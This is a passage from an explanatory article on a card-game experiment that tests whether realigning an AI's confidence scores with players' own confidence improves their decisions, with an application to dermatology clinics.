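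One possible reason is that alignment makes a good policy easier to find, as the theory of learning suggests. But each person played only 24 rounds, which left little chance to learn. The researchers suspect that with more rounds, people would learn when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. An experiment with several hundred rounds per person could show whether the gap between the groups grows or disappears.

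### The same cards with a realigned AI

The fourth group allows a fairer test because its cards had the same bias as the worst-aligned group's, and only the AI's confidence differed. The researchers realigned that confidence with the binning method described earlier, using four levels of the player's confidence and five bins for the AI's original score at each level. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12 and the expected alignment error fell by about two thirds, while the ECE hardly changed.

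Players with the realigned AI ended on the better colour about 2 percentage points more often, whether or not they had started with it.

| First guess | Gain from realigned AI | Odds in favour of a real gain |
|---|---|---|
| The better colour | 2 points | Over 100 to 1 |
| The worse colour | 2 points | 2.59 to 1 |

Odds of 2.59 to 1 mean a probability of about 72%, so the second gain could easily be chance. The first gain is well supported, and it occurred in the rounds where the other comparison had found a slight loss. The realigned AI seems to have helped mainly by misleading people less often.

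A gain of 2 percentage points is small, amounting over 24 rounds to about one better guess for every two players. If the pile is split 60:40, choosing the better colour raises the chance of winning from 40% to 60%, so the gain would produce about one extra win for every ten players. At £0.12 a point, the average player would earn about two pence more.

Even here, alignment wasn't the only change. The realigned number takes account of what the player has already said, so it can contain more information than the original, as in the earlier example with moles. The players in the fourth group may therefore have gained because their AI was more accurate. Testing this would have required another group whose AI was as accurate on its own as the realigned one, but no better aligned than the original. The answer matters to a developer choosing a metric to optimise, though perhaps not to a clinic that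 only wants better decisions.

Uneven exclusions could also have affected such a small difference. The researchers dropped 17 of 102 players from the worst-aligned group and 9 of 100 from the realigned group. Dropping more careless players from the worst-aligned group would probably have made realignment look less useful than it was.

There are other reasons to think that realignment could help more than this. The repaired AI still had a maximum alignment error of 0.12, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit with finer bins or more data. All groups heard that the AI could see the whole pile but might make errors of an unknown kind. The players didn't know that the AI had also used their own confidence, and telling them might have stopped them from counting their own opinion twice.

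The realignment would be harder to carry out in our doctor's clinic. The researchers fitted it to about 6,200 rounds from 260 players, using the exact share of red cards in the pile for each round. A biopsy gives only a yes or a no, so estimates from the same number of moles would be noisier.

The clinic could first check whether realignment is worth the effort. With a smaller set of biopsy results and doctors' unaided confidence, it could compare the best monotone policy with the best policy of any kind, as the appendix does for the card game. If the two perform about equally well, misalignment does little to worsen the decisions of a doctor who follows a monotone policy. Any benefit from realignment would then have to come from making the AI's confidence more informative on its own or easier for doctors to use, and the clinic could test that only by giving doctors the new scores.
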